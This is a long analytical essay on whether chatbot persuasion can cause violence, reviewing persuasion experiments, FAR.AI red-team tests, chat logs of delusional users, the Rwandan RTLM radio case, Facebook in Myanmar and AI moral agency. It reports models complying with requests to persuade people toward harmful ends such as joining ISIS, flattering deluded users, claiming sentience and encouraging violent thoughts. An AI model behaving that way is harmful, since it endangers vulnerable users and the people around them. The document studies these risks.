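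If violence works the same way, a chatbot could have little effect on a peaceful person and still prompt someone who already approves of violence to act. That is far from certain, because signing a petition takes a minute and carries almost no risk. When the researchers asked for more effort, by letting people click a screen up to 100 times to raise money, those who had talked to the persuasive model made only 2.3 more clicks than the control group. That difference was partly due to a single petition and was not statistically significant without it. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether their results extend even to vaccination or dieting.

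### Eight weeks of covert argument

Most persuasion experiments pay people to discuss a chosen subject with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a service like ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from three US states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

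The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions of a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Everyone else had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some people with the ordinary chatbot had a single conversation with one that openly argued against their view.

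The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). The one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, that amounts to a change in support of 1 percentage point from the covert argument, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and 21 points from the open conversation.

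One reason is that 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to bring the subject up. Allowing for this roughly doubles the estimated effect, to 0.068, which is still far below 0.36. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open group. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings encountered more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest openings, but did not change their minds any more than they did.

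These results are reassuring about the risk that a company might secretly steer its users' politics, but less so about the people in the lawsuits. Those people allegedly brought up the dangerous subject themselves, often for months, and received replies devoted to it. In that respect, their conversations were more like the open one in the experiment. But the experiment's chatbot argued against the user, whereas the complaint about Stein-Erik Soelberg is that ChatGPT agreed with him.

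### Talking people into conspiracy theories

False beliefs about hidden enemies are closer to Soelberg's case than opinions about government payments are. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers instructed a model to argue for or against it. The experiments had no control group without persuasion because earlier studies had found that people who discussed something unrelated hardly changed their beliefs.

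The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without most of its safeguards. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The ordinary GPT-4o was about as persuasive as this version in both directions, so its safeguards made little difference. Telling the model to use only accurate information cut the rise to 4.6 points, partly because it sometimes ended up arguing against the theory. It could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out the context. For a court considering negligence, how easy this precaution is to take may matter as much as the size of the effect.

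Individual reactions varied widely. One participant suspected that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After talking to the ordinary GPT-4o, this person's confidence in the theory rose from 49% to 99%, and they began to write about standing up to people in power. Such large changes were unusual. In the first experiment, 7% of those who heard the case for a theory moved at least 40 points towards it. Across all four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, but frequent users were harder to persuade. That counts against the idea that heavy users are generally the most suggestible, though people who use a chatbot often don't necessarily depend on it.

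Belief in the theory rose more than people's willingness to spread it. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 each raised belief by more than 20 points. The share of participants who said they would publicly post in favour of the theory rose by less than 9 percentage points, and that rise could have been due to chance. The researchers asked only about hypothetical posts to avoid putting real misinformation online.

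After each experiment, a model corrected the false claims it had made, and participants' belief fell below its starting level. This protected the participants, but it also means nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted without a correction, which someone using a chatbot alone would not get.

### Willingness to persuade and success at it

Unlike the other models in the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 followed the instruction to promote a conspiracy theory only 21% of the time. It usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points on average. This result shows little about how persuasive GPT-5.2 would be if it tried, because how often a model tries to persuade people is separate from how much they change when it does.

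FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tests whether models will try to persuade users on subjects where researchers could not ethically test whether the persuasion works. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. One model receives instructions to persuade, a second plays the user, and a third judges whether the first has tried to. The 600 topics range from whether cake is better than pie to kidnapping for ransom. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), the paper behind the test, reports that the judging model mostly agreed with human assessors.

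In 2025 many leading models would try to persuade people of harmful things when asked. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade a simulated user to join the terrorist group ISIS, and even Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, complied in about 30% of the plainly harmful cases. FAR.AI informed Google, which began working on the problem. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never complied on such topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had got worse, complying about 90% of the time when set to reason briefly before answering and about 25% when set to reason at length.

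The chance that a request leads to a persuaded listener is the chance that the model tries to persuade, multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. A model that tries 90% of the time may therefore not persuade 90% of people, or anyone. If such an argument persuaded one listener in 10,000, a model that always tried would persuade 20 people in 200,000, and a model that tried 5% of the time would persuade one. So a low rate of attempts protects people even if nobody knows the success rate.

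FAR.AI's test is most relevant to a recruiter who wants to use a model on other people. The claim in Soelberg's case is that ChatGPT followed his lead, not that anyone instructed it to make him violent. A model could refuse every request in the test and still go along with a deluded user after months of conversation.

### Flattery and delusions

Experiments on sycophancy come closer to that situation, because the model supports what the user already thinks. Cheng and colleagues had people consult a model about a personal conflict, and randomly assigned them either flattering replies or replies that disapproved of what they had done. Compared with the people who were criticized, those who were flattered were surer that they were in the right, by about 1.1 points on the rating scale, and less willing to repair the relationship, by about half a point. Because the assignment was random, the replies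 very likely caused these differences. The harm was modest, however, and part of the difference may come from the effect of criticism on the other group.

A chatbot that agrees with people does not always make their views more extreme. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discussed a political issue with a chatbot that represented either their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. People liked the conversation most when the chatbot represented their own party and agreed with them. Yet their positions on the issue became no more extreme than those of people whose chatbot disagreed. The conversations had at most four exchanges, so we can't infer from this experiment what hundreds of exchanges would do.

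The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. Since then, doctors and journalists have described many cases. The most detailed evidence comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to label each of 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. Four-fifths of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

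The chatbots flattered the users in more than 70% of their messages. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient, and in all but one of the logs it claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation went on for more than twice as long on average. This is only a correlation, and people already absorbed in a conversation may have been more likely to express such feelings.

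The users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages. Moore and colleagues say in one place that the chatbot encouraged these thoughts a third of the time, and in another that it did so 17% of the time. The chatbot discouraged violence in only about a sixth of cases. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, then take revenge if he still wanted to.

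The logs show that a commercial chatbot can encourage violent thoughts in someone who is seriously deluded, but not how often this happens or whether it made the users worse. Moore and colleagues looked for people who had come to harm, finding many of them through a support group, and had no similar logs from people who had not been harmed. The chatbots might have flattered healthy users just as much. The 82 messages came from at most 19 people, so a few users could account for most of them.

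Other study designs have different weaknesses. Researchers cited by Moore and colleagues searched psychiatrists' notes and found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have been harmful. Such notes include people who never joined a support group, but they miss anyone who did not see a psychiatrist or did not mention the chatbot. Computer simulations suggest that a flattering chatbot could lead a user into delusions, but the simulated user's beliefs depend on the researchers' assumptions. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test of how chatbots behave with deluded users, stresses the need for realistic long conversations with vulnerable people, which ordinary collections of chat logs do not capture.

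### Experiments that asked about violence

At least two experiments have measured support for political violence after a conversation with a chatbot. For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,042 Americans who held conspiratorial views about the assassination of the political activist Charlie Kirk, about a week after it happened in September 2025. Some chatted with a model that tried to talk them out of these views, while others read a list of facts or discussed something unrelated.

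The debunking conversation reduced participants' belief in their own theories by about 7 points out of 100 compared with the unrelated chat, but had no detectable effect on support for political violence. That support averaged 12 out of 100 in both groups, so there was little room for it to fall. The average could mean that everyone expressed slight support, or that a few people expressed a great deal.

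Kim and colleagues also asked about support for violence against political opponents and found no meaningful change, but neither experiment tried to increase such support. No published experiment appears to have had a chatbot argue for violence and then measured whether people came to favour it, and none has measured violent behaviour.

### What separates these results from violence

People in these experiments lost very little by giving away 20 pence or signing a petition, while someone who commits murder risks prison or death and has to overcome a strong reluctance to kill. The experiments therefore probably overstate how far a chatbot could move most people towards violence. There was also a gap between believing a conspiracy theory and being willing to post about it, and a real attack is a much bigger step than a post. But the experiments may not overstate the effect on people who are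 already close to acting, because models mobilise people who already agree.

Most of the models in the experiments also had instructions to persuade, and the participants were paid to listen. An ordinary chatbot has no instructions to promote violence, and its users can leave whenever they like, which also suggests a smaller effect in everyday use. This inference is weaker for a user who loves or depends on a chatbot, because that person may listen more closely than a paid participant would.

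Averages could hide a much larger effect on a few people. Suppose a chatbot could turn one user in 100,000 violent. An experiment with 3,000 people would have about a 3% chance of including at least one such person. If all 3,000 talked to the chatbot and none became violent, the result would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one in 1,000, since (1 − 1/1,000)³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Among a billion users, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean a million people. The true rate must be far lower, but experiments of this size could not show that.

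People in a mental health crisis are also unlikely to sign up for a paid survey. OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed signs of a mental health emergency in a given week. If that rate still holds, a billion users would include about 700,000 people showing such signs each week. ChatGPT's replies can matter to these people even if it didn't cause their crises.

It is harder to say how the effects of months of conversation differ from those of minutes, because nobody has randomly assigned people to months of intense conversation about a grievance. The effect of a single conversation mostly fades, which suggests that an old conversation may have little to do with a later attack. But a user who returns every night renews the effect before it can fade, and may stop seeing the people who would have contradicted the chatbot. Velez and colleagues found no clear sign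 that the effect grew over eight weeks, though their chatbot mentioned its subject only a few times to each person.

Nobody should run an experiment in which a chatbot encourages a participant's grievance. Kowal and colleagues say that researchers cannot ethically test on people whether models succeed in persuading them of extreme and dangerous ideas. The effect could be large or nonexistent, so the lack of such an experiment is not evidence for either side in a lawsuit.

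Companies could learn more without exposing anyone to a new risk. For example, OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update changed the replies to a huge number of people. If some users got the update earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their mental state, the company could compare how often the two groups wrote about harming someone. Attacks would probably be too rare to compare, but violent messages might be common enough. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline conversations with independent researchers, who could make such comparisons too.

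## Whether words from a machine can cause mass violence

"Mass violence" can mean one attack that kills or injures several people, such as the shooting at Florida State University. It can also mean organised killing across a population, with thousands of killers and sometimes hundreds of thousands of victims. Evidence that a chatbot could cause one kind of violence is only weak evidence about whether it could cause the other.

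To cause a single attack, a model's words would have to change what one person decides or help him carry it out. Organised killing needs thousands of people to act together, and each decides whether to join in partly by watching what others do and whether anyone punishes them. No language model is known to have set off killing on that scale, so the best evidence comes from older media, above all a radio station in Rwanda.

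### Hills and hate radio

Between April and July 1994, Rwandan soldiers, militias and civilians killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority, along with many Hutus who opposed the killing. The massacres began after attackers shot down President Juvénal Habyarimana's plane on 6 April and Hutu extremists took over the government. RTLM, which writers later nicknamed "radio machete", was a private station that Hutu hardliners had launched the year before. It called for the extermination of the Tutsis, and its presenters often referred to them as cockroaches.

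Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, tried to measure how much violence the station caused. He could not simply compare listeners with non-listeners, because people who already hated Tutsis may have been more eager to listen. He also could not simply compare places near the transmitters with places far away, because the station's founders had probably chosen the sites to reach likely supporters.

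Instead, he used Rwanda's hills, which can block a radio signal from one village and leave the next with clear reception. He entered the details of RTLM's two transmitters and a map of the terrain into radio engineering software to calculate how much of each of 1,065 villages the signal reached. He then compared villages within the same commune (a small district), allowing for their altitude and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception depended mostly on whether a hilltop happened to stand in the way.

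Yanagizawa-Drott measured violence by counting the people whom local courts later prosecuted in each village. In total, about 77,000 were prosecuted for organised violence, mainly with militias, and 432,000 for less organised acts. Villages with radio coverage one standard deviation higher had 12 to 13% more participants. Reception of another station, which had not called for genocide, made no difference, so the effect does not seem to come from simply having a radio signal.

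Militia violence in a village was also higher when more people in neighbouring villages could receive RTLM. He estimates that this spread between villages added about 16,000 participants in militia violence, compared with 6,000 from reception in their own village. In total, he attributes about 51,000 participants, or 10% of all participants, to the station. These figures count people prosecuted rather than deaths. The estimate covers only what RTLM added to a genocide that the state was already organising, so it can't be used to judge whether broadcasts could have started one.

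### Objections to the estimate

*Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* describes a 2002 survey by the political scientist Straus of 210 genocide perpetrators in 15 Rwandan prisons. About 85% of those who answered the question about radio said it had not led them to take part, and none named it as their main reason. Most said that an official, a local notable or a group of violent men had recruited them in person. Their denials are somewhat more believable because blaming the radio would have given them an excuse.

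Straus also doubts that the timing fits. Most of the killing took place before mid-May, but the most inflammatory broadcasts on record came later. The violence did not consistently start first in the areas RTLM probably reached. The judges who tried RTLM's founders listed about ten attacks that followed the broadcast of a name or place, and Straus notes that even 200 would be a small share of the total.

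This part of Straus's case has gaps. Richards, Baele and Coan (2019), in *Studying “Radio Machete”*, point out that he analysed only 34 translated transcripts. By his own count, just four of them definitely came from the worst month. Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott also disagree about the power of the transmitter on Mount Muhe. Straus cites a technician who testified that it was weaker than the 100-watt one in the capital, Kigali, while Yanagizawa-Drott, using data from a government agency, puts it at 1,000 watts. If the agency is right, RTLM reached more of the country than Straus assumed.

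Straus's and Yanagizawa-Drott's main findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppose RTLM persuaded a village leader, who then went from house to house gathering men. Those men would truthfully say that a neighbour had recruited them, and Yanagizawa-Drott's method would still attribute their participation to the station. Straus found that perpetrators who said radio had incited them were more violent and more often leaders, though such men may have chosen RTLM because they already shared its views. He concludes that the station had a "marginal but real impact". Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II*, which discusses an early version of Yanagizawa-Drott's paper, adds that a local estimate like his cannot disprove Straus's claim that the broadcasts mattered only in a wider context of violence.

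In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning (2018), who worked for the free-speech organisation FIRE, questions whether radio reception in a village shows who was listening. He notes that Rwandans listened in bars, at markets and at work. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then came down and told people what he had heard.

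Danning also tested whether data on radio reception helped predict violence. He fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three-quarters of the villages, used it to predict the rest, and repeated this many times with and without the reception data. The model correctly ranked two random villages by violence 64.4% of the time with the data and 64.5% of the time without it.

Neither objection refutes the estimate. If people with poor reception at home listened elsewhere, the villages differed less in what they heard than in their reception, which would normally make RTLM's effect look smaller than it was. The estimate could instead be too high if the terrain that blocked the signal also influenced where people lived and how they behaved. The prediction test could also miss a real effect, because a cause that accounts for a tenth of participation may barely improve predictions when villages differ in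 many other ways.

Danning cites another re-analysis, in which Hollie Nyseth Brehm compared whole communes and found no significant link between RTLM coverage and the level of killing. But comparing whole communes leaves out the differences between neighbouring villages that Yanagizawa-Drott relied on. In earlier work, Nyseth Brehm had found that killing started sooner in communes with better coverage. The 10% figure is therefore uncertain, but the claim that RTLM had no effect is hard to defend. In a piece for FIRE, Danning accepts that some broadcasts helped people who were already killing, but doubts that they inspired ordinary people to start.

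### The judgment against the media founders

In December 2003 the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda convicted two founders of the radio station RTLM, Ferdinand Nahimana and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, and the newspaper editor Hassan Ngeze of genocide and of inciting it. The presiding judge, Navanethem Pillay, said that Nahimana had caused thousands of deaths "without a firearm", according to *UN Court Slashes Sentences on Media Bosses* (2007).

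The ICTR's *The Prosecutor v. Ferdinand Nahimana, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, Hassan Ngeze* (2003) describes evidence that a former prosecutor in Kigali crossed at least four roadblocks on 10 April and found the men at each listening to the radio station RTLM. It also describes a broadcast on 14 March in which RTLM accused Manzi Sudi Fadi of working with Tutsi rebels and read out a letter naming his family. An investigator later learned that the whole family was murdered during the genocide.

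In 2007 an appeals court found that RTLM's broadcasts after 6 April had contributed significantly to acts of genocide, but that the evidence did not prove this of earlier ones, according to the ICTR's *Summary of Judgement* (2007). It therefore reversed the two founders' genocide convictions so far as they rested on the radio station. Nahimana had played no active part in the later broadcasts, and nobody had proved that Barayagwiza still controlled the journalists. Barayagwiza remained guilty of genocide because he had supervised roadblocks and told the men there to kill Tutsis. The court reduced the three men's sentences to between 30 and 35 years, as *Three Appeals Chamber Hearings During the Week* (2007) reports.

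Directly and publicly inciting genocide is a crime even if nobody acts on it, so Nahimana's remaining conviction for incitement does not show that RTLM caused any deaths. The court convicted him because he knew, or had reason to know, what his journalists were broadcasting and failed to prevent or punish it. Only the finding that the later broadcasts contributed significantly to genocide concerns causation, and it leaves open whether the killings would have happened without them.

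The appeals court's distinction between the two periods makes sense. Before 6 April, a listener who attacked a neighbour had no assurance that the state would protect him. After that date, the station broadcasting the same hatred spoke for the people in power, and the militias were already killing.

### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts in western Myanmar, the army began killing Rohingya Muslims and burning their villages. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission considered 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate.

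For most internet users in Myanmar at the time, Facebook was the internet. Nationalist monks, politicians and soldiers used it to describe the Rohingya as invaders, rapists and animals. In March 2018, Marzuki Darusman, chair of the UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar, said that social media had played a "determining role". In its written report later that year, the mission was more careful, describing the role of social media as significant and Facebook's response as slow and ineffective, but saying that the extent to which posts had led to violence still needed investigation. The mission also regretted that Facebook could not provide figures on hate speech in the country.

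Facebook admitted in November 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence offline. Reuters had reported that in early 2015 the company had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that Facebook's algorithms had promoted hateful posts because such posts kept people's attention. If so, the company's software did more than host the posts, though people still wrote them.

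No one seems to have estimated Facebook's effect on violence the way Yanagizawa-Drott estimated RTLM's. Danning cites a 2017 study by Anna Bergren and Catie Snow Bailard, who found less violent conflict in parts of Myanmar with better mobile phone coverage. But coverage is a poor measure of exposure to hateful posts, and the study was too early to include the army's campaign.

The evidence is more direct for a much smaller outbreak. In July 2014 a false accusation of rape against a Muslim teashop owner spread on Facebook, mobs formed in Mandalay, and two men died. The authorities blocked Facebook and imposed a curfew. The violence soon stopped, but it is hard to know which measure worked.

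### Organisers, weapons and impunity

Rwanda's hardliners controlled key army units and had militias that reached down to the villages. The militias handed out weapons and put up roadblocks. RTLM told Hutus that nobody would punish them for killing Tutsis or taking their property, and this was true. It also warned that anyone who refused would count as an accomplice of the enemy, and soldiers and militias did kill thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. Many listeners could reliably tell from the broadcasts what the authorities would do to them.

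Propaganda was often not enough where the authorities hesitated. Danning describes research by Omar McDoom in Maraba, a commune in the south, where killing began almost two weeks after the president's death but only a day after the country's new leader visited. Within four days the attackers had killed most of the Tutsis there. Maraba had poor radio reception, so the case shows that local organisers could do without RTLM, but it is not a good test of the station's power.

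Myanmar's army depended even less on persuading the public. It had soldiers, a chain of command and weapons, and its officers had little reason to expect prosecution. The state had also denied most Rohingya citizenship for decades. Facebook may have made neighbours more willing to join in and the public more willing to approve, but soldiers who burned villages under orders did not need online encouragement.

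A chatbot that urged a million people to kill their neighbours would give them no militia to join and no protection from arrest. But RTLM needed organisers too, and its broadcasts still seem to have increased the number of killers, so the need for organisers doesn't prove that words have no effect. An army or militia could use a language model to write propaganda in many languages and adapt it to each reader. The organisers would supply the intent and the protection from punishment, and the model would be one of their tools. The developer's position would then be closer to Facebook's than to RTLM's.

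### Stochastic terrorism

People who commit a single attack often act without an organisation. "Stochastic terrorism" ("stochastic" means governed by chance) is a popular name for one way speech might cause such attacks. The term spread after an anonymous blogger used it in 2011 about broadcasters who vilified their opponents. The idea is that telling millions of people that a group or a politician is evil and dangerous makes it likely that one of them will attack, although nobody can predict who or when. The speaker can then deny responsibility because he never told anyone to attack.

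The statistical part of this idea is sound. An insurer can predict roughly how many houses will burn down next year, but not which ones. Similarly, a speaker with ten million listeners could contribute to a murder by influencing only one of them.

Critics object that the idea has no clear limit. Almost any serious accusation, even a true one, could move somebody to violence. If a newspaper reports that a company has knowingly poisoned a town's water, a reader may shoot one of the directors, but few people would want the newspaper to stay silent. The risk of violence is a good reason to check such a story with extra care, but that is a much milder response than treating its author as a terrorist.

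People can also easily blame words for violence without evidence. In 2011 a gunman in Arizona killed six people and badly wounded the congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords. Many commentators blamed a map on which Sarah Palin's political committee had marked Giffords's district with crosshairs. Nobody established that the gunman had seen it, and his interest in Giffords went back to 2007, about three years before the map appeared.

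Courts can deal with some dangerous speech without deciding whether it makes a stranger more likely to attack. In 2002 a federal appeals court held anti-abortion activists liable over "wanted" posters of doctors and a website that listed doctors' names and crossed out those whom gunmen had killed. The judges treated the material as a threat to the doctors.

The word "terrorism" fits chatbots poorly, because terrorists want to frighten people and nobody at a chatbot company is trying to provoke attacks. A chatbot also has no single message or target. But the statistical argument still applies, because a product with a billion users could slightly raise the number of attacks without anyone intending it.

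### A small increase among a billion users

Suppose that a billion people use a chatbot, that without it one in ten million of them would commit an attack with several victims each year, and that the chatbot raises this rate by 3%. All these numbers are invented. The number of extra attacks per year would be

1,000,000,000 × (1 / 10,000,000) × 0.03 = 3

There would be 103 attacks instead of 100. If each killed four people, the chatbot would cost 12 lives a year.

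Nobody would notice three extra attacks a year. When attacks happen independently at an average of 100 a year, chance alone typically moves the yearly total up or down by about 10. Even if researchers knew the underlying rate exactly and it never changed, they would need more than 40 years of data to distinguish the increase from chance at the usual standard of significance. In reality, the rate keeps changing with gun laws, politics and the economy.

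The statistics also could not show which three of the 103 attacks the chatbot caused. For each attack, the probability that the chatbot caused it is 3/103, or about 3%, so no family could win a lawsuit on statistics alone.

Chat logs might reveal which three if the 3% comes from a large effect on a few people, but the logs may all look much the same if it comes from a slight effect on many people who were already close to violence.

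In a dispute over proximate cause, the victim can usually show how the defendant's conduct led to the injury, and the parties argue about whether the defendant could have foreseen it. Here the company could foresee roughly how many extra attacks there would be, but no family could prove that the attack that harmed them was one of the extra ones. Proximate cause requires a link between particular conduct and a particular harm, so a court that looks at one attack at a time could reject all 103 claims without making a mistake in any of them, and the company would pay nothing for 12 deaths.

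Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules when victims could not prove who had harmed them. In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), a woman blamed her tumour on a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, but she could not tell which company had made the pills. The Supreme Court of California allowed her to recover from the manufacturers in proportion to their shares of the market. Her case differs from the invented example because she lacked only the name of the maker, while 100 of the 103 attacks in the example had nothing to do with the product.

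A court could in theory make the company pay 3% of every family's losses, which would add up to about the right total. But most of the money would go to families the chatbot had not harmed, and nobody knows the true percentage. It might be negative if chatbots calm more people than they provoke. A regulator has an easier task because it can require safer design based on the expected number of deaths, as it does when it limits air pollution, without identifying anyone who would have died.

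### How a chatbot differs from a broadcaster

The calculation assumes that each person decides alone. In Rwanda they did not, which is one reason a broadcaster can have an effect that a chatbot lacks. The men at a roadblock heard RTLM together, and each knew that the others had heard it too. Someone deciding whether to join a mob is safer attacking with 50 others than alone, and a private conversation can't assure him that anyone else is coming. Yanagizawa-Drott found that militia violence spread mostly between villages, which suggests that much of RTLM's effect came from listeners who then involved other people.

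The advantage of a private conversation is that it can be tailored to one person. RTLM's presenters had to say the same thing to everyone, while a chatbot can respond to one man's quarrel with his employer, answer his doubts and continue for months. The experiments on persuasion also found that a model can supply more facts and arguments than a human can in the same time. Privacy is less of an obstacle when someone plans an attack alone, because he does not need to know that others will join him. It also means that no friend is listening who might object.

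RTLM's signal reached about a fifth of the population of a small country, according to the data that Danning re-analysed. A billion people can use one chatbot, and a fault introduced in an update may affect all of them within days. But each user has a separate conversation, and most want help with things like homework or recipes. A tendency to flatter doesn't contribute to killings unless the user brings up something dangerous.

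RTLM also had the authority to promise credibly that killers would go free, which a chatbot lacks. Some users nevertheless trust a chatbot more than they trust any official, as Jonathan Gavalas allegedly did when Gemini sent him to Miami's airport. That kind of trust could lead one isolated person to attack, but it would not organise a population, because that person's neighbours don't share it. A government could change this by running a chatbot under its own name and using it to tell citizens what it expects of them. The chatbot would then have RTLM's standing and could still tailor its message.

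A developer can also train a chatbot to reject requests for propaganda and to challenge a user who talks about killing, whereas a transmitter sends out whatever the presenter says. FAR.AI's tests showed that models differ greatly in how often they refuse. Refusals work better against obviously harmful requests than against danger that builds up over months of sympathetic replies, and people can train the refusals out of an open-weight model.

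### Whether a model is strong enough

People who think a model could cause a single attack need only claim that it could push someone who is already angry, deluded or half-decided into violence, and a billion users include some people like that. The petition experiments suggest that models are good at getting people to act on views they already hold, and Moore and colleagues' chat logs contain replies that encouraged violent thoughts. People have also talked others into murder. In August 1969, Charles Manson's followers killed at least seven people in Los Angeles on his instructions. They lived with him, took drugs with him and depended on him, so words alone did not give him that power. But a few chatbot users also become isolated and dependent.

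Sceptics reply that no court or study has yet established that a chatbot caused an attack with several victims. The effects of most persuasion fade, and people who commit such attacks usually have old grievances and many other influences. If chatbots were a powerful cause of mass killing, one might expect attacks to have become more common as more people used them. By early December 2025, a database kept by the Associated Press, USA Today and Northeastern University had recorded 17 mass killings in the United States that year, the fewest since 2006. This is good evidence against a very large effect, unless something else was pushing the number down at the same time, but it can't rule out an increase of a few per cent.

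The two sides could accept all of this evidence and still disagree about people who were already close to violence. Sceptics think such people would have found encouragement elsewhere or needed none. The other side thinks some of them would have calmed down, told a friend or lost interest if the chatbot had not kept the grievance alive. Both kinds of people probably exist, in unknown proportions. It seems likely that a model's words could tip someone into an attack, because human words sometimes do and chatbots can now converse as persuasively as people. Nobody knows how often this happens, or whether it has happened at all.

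They also use "strong enough" in different ways. It can mean that the words would lead anyone who heard them to attack, and in that sense no chatbot is strong enough, and neither was RTLM. It can also mean that the attack would not have happened without the words, which requires only a weak influence on a susceptible person. The second meaning is the test for cause in fact in both law and ordinary morality, so a sceptic can't rule out causation by pointing out that millions of people had similar conversations and hurt nobody.

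For organised killing, the sceptics have the better case if the model acts alone, because nothing in the evidence from Rwanda or Myanmar suggests that words could produce a genocide without an army, a militia or a compliant state. Their case is weaker where such a force already exists. RTLM may have added about a tenth to the number of participants by broadcasting the same programme to everyone, and nobody knows whether a model used by the same organisers would add more or less.

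## Whether a language model can itself be to blame

The Rwanda tribunal tried the founders of the radio station RTLM. Blaming the station's transmitter on Mount Muhe would have made no sense, because a transmitter knows nothing about what it broadcasts, even when it helps to cause thousands of deaths. Many people would say the same of a language model, though the comparison is imperfect because a model composes its own words, and some models now carry out long tasks on a computer without a person approving each step.

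Something can act without being open to blame. When a dog bites a postman, people blame its owner. Philosophers call something a "moral agent" if others can fairly blame it. Besides having control and knowledge, a moral agent must act for reasons and understand what it is doing. Many philosophers add that it must be able to take in criticism and answer it.

### The case for "only a tool"

Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems play a part in human moral action but cannot be moral agents, because they have no intentions of their own and any aims they seem to have come from their designers and users. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that if the law treated machines as persons, a company could let a machine with no money take the blame, much as a dishonest businessman hides behind a shell company.

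Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, applies the work of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas to language models. On Habermas's account, a competent speaker implicitly claims that what they say is true, that it is appropriate to say, and that they mean it. These claims depend, respectively, on the speaker's relationship with the world, with other people, and with their own inner life. Monti argues that a chatbot has none of these relationships, because its statements about the world derive from other people's texts, it does not share a social life with its users as their equal, and it has no feelings to express. He calls chatbots "linguistic machines", which perform well in conversation without being agents who communicate.

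Monti's argument is most convincing about sincerity. If a chatbot tells a lonely user that it loves him, it may have no feeling for the words to express, although Monti assumes, without trying to prove it, that models have no inner states. He is less convincing about truth, because a model that runs a program, reads the error message and corrects its mistake is checking its output against something outside the text it learned from.

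### The case for some form of agency

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that we can decide whether a machine is an agent without asking if it has a mind. They count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside trigger, and can change its own rules of behavior. They call an agent a moral agent if its actions can do moral good or harm. A language model working alone on a long task arguably qualifies as a moral agent, while a chatbot that waits for each message is more doubtful.

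But Floridi and Sanders use "moral agent" in a weaker sense than most philosophers do. They say such a machine is accountable but not responsible, meaning that engineers may modify, disconnect or delete it, though it does not deserve blame. Someone who thinks a model is only a tool could accept nearly all of this, since people also repair or scrap dangerous tools.

People blame companies, even though a company has no brain or feelings, and they don't always just mean the staff. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can make judgements about the options, and has enough control to act on those judgements. List later argued, in 2021, that an AI system could in principle meet the same conditions.

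The comparison with companies is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only a living creature can be to blame. However, a company contains people who can read a complaint, feel ashamed and vote to change a policy. It may be fair to blame a company only because of those people, in which case the comparison does not show that a machine with no people inside it can be to blame.

Patrick Butlin offered a more technical argument in 2024, based on reinforcement learning. A system trained this way produces certain outputs because similar ones led to rewards, which Butlin thinks is enough for a minimal kind of agency. If the system also predicts the results of its options before choosing, he thinks it is reasonable to say that it acts for reasons. Many recent chatbots write out a plan before they act, so some may come close to this second description. But fitting it doesn't seem to be enough for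 blame, since a chess program might fit it too and nobody blames chess programs for their moves.

### Reasons and understanding

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that a person has the control needed for blame if the process behind their action can recognise reasons, including moral ones, and sometimes acts on them. A model seems to pass at least part of this test. If a man asks how to open a locked car because his baby is inside, a well-trained model tells him and urges him to call for help, but it refuses if he writes that the car belongs to his ex-wife and he wants to frighten her.

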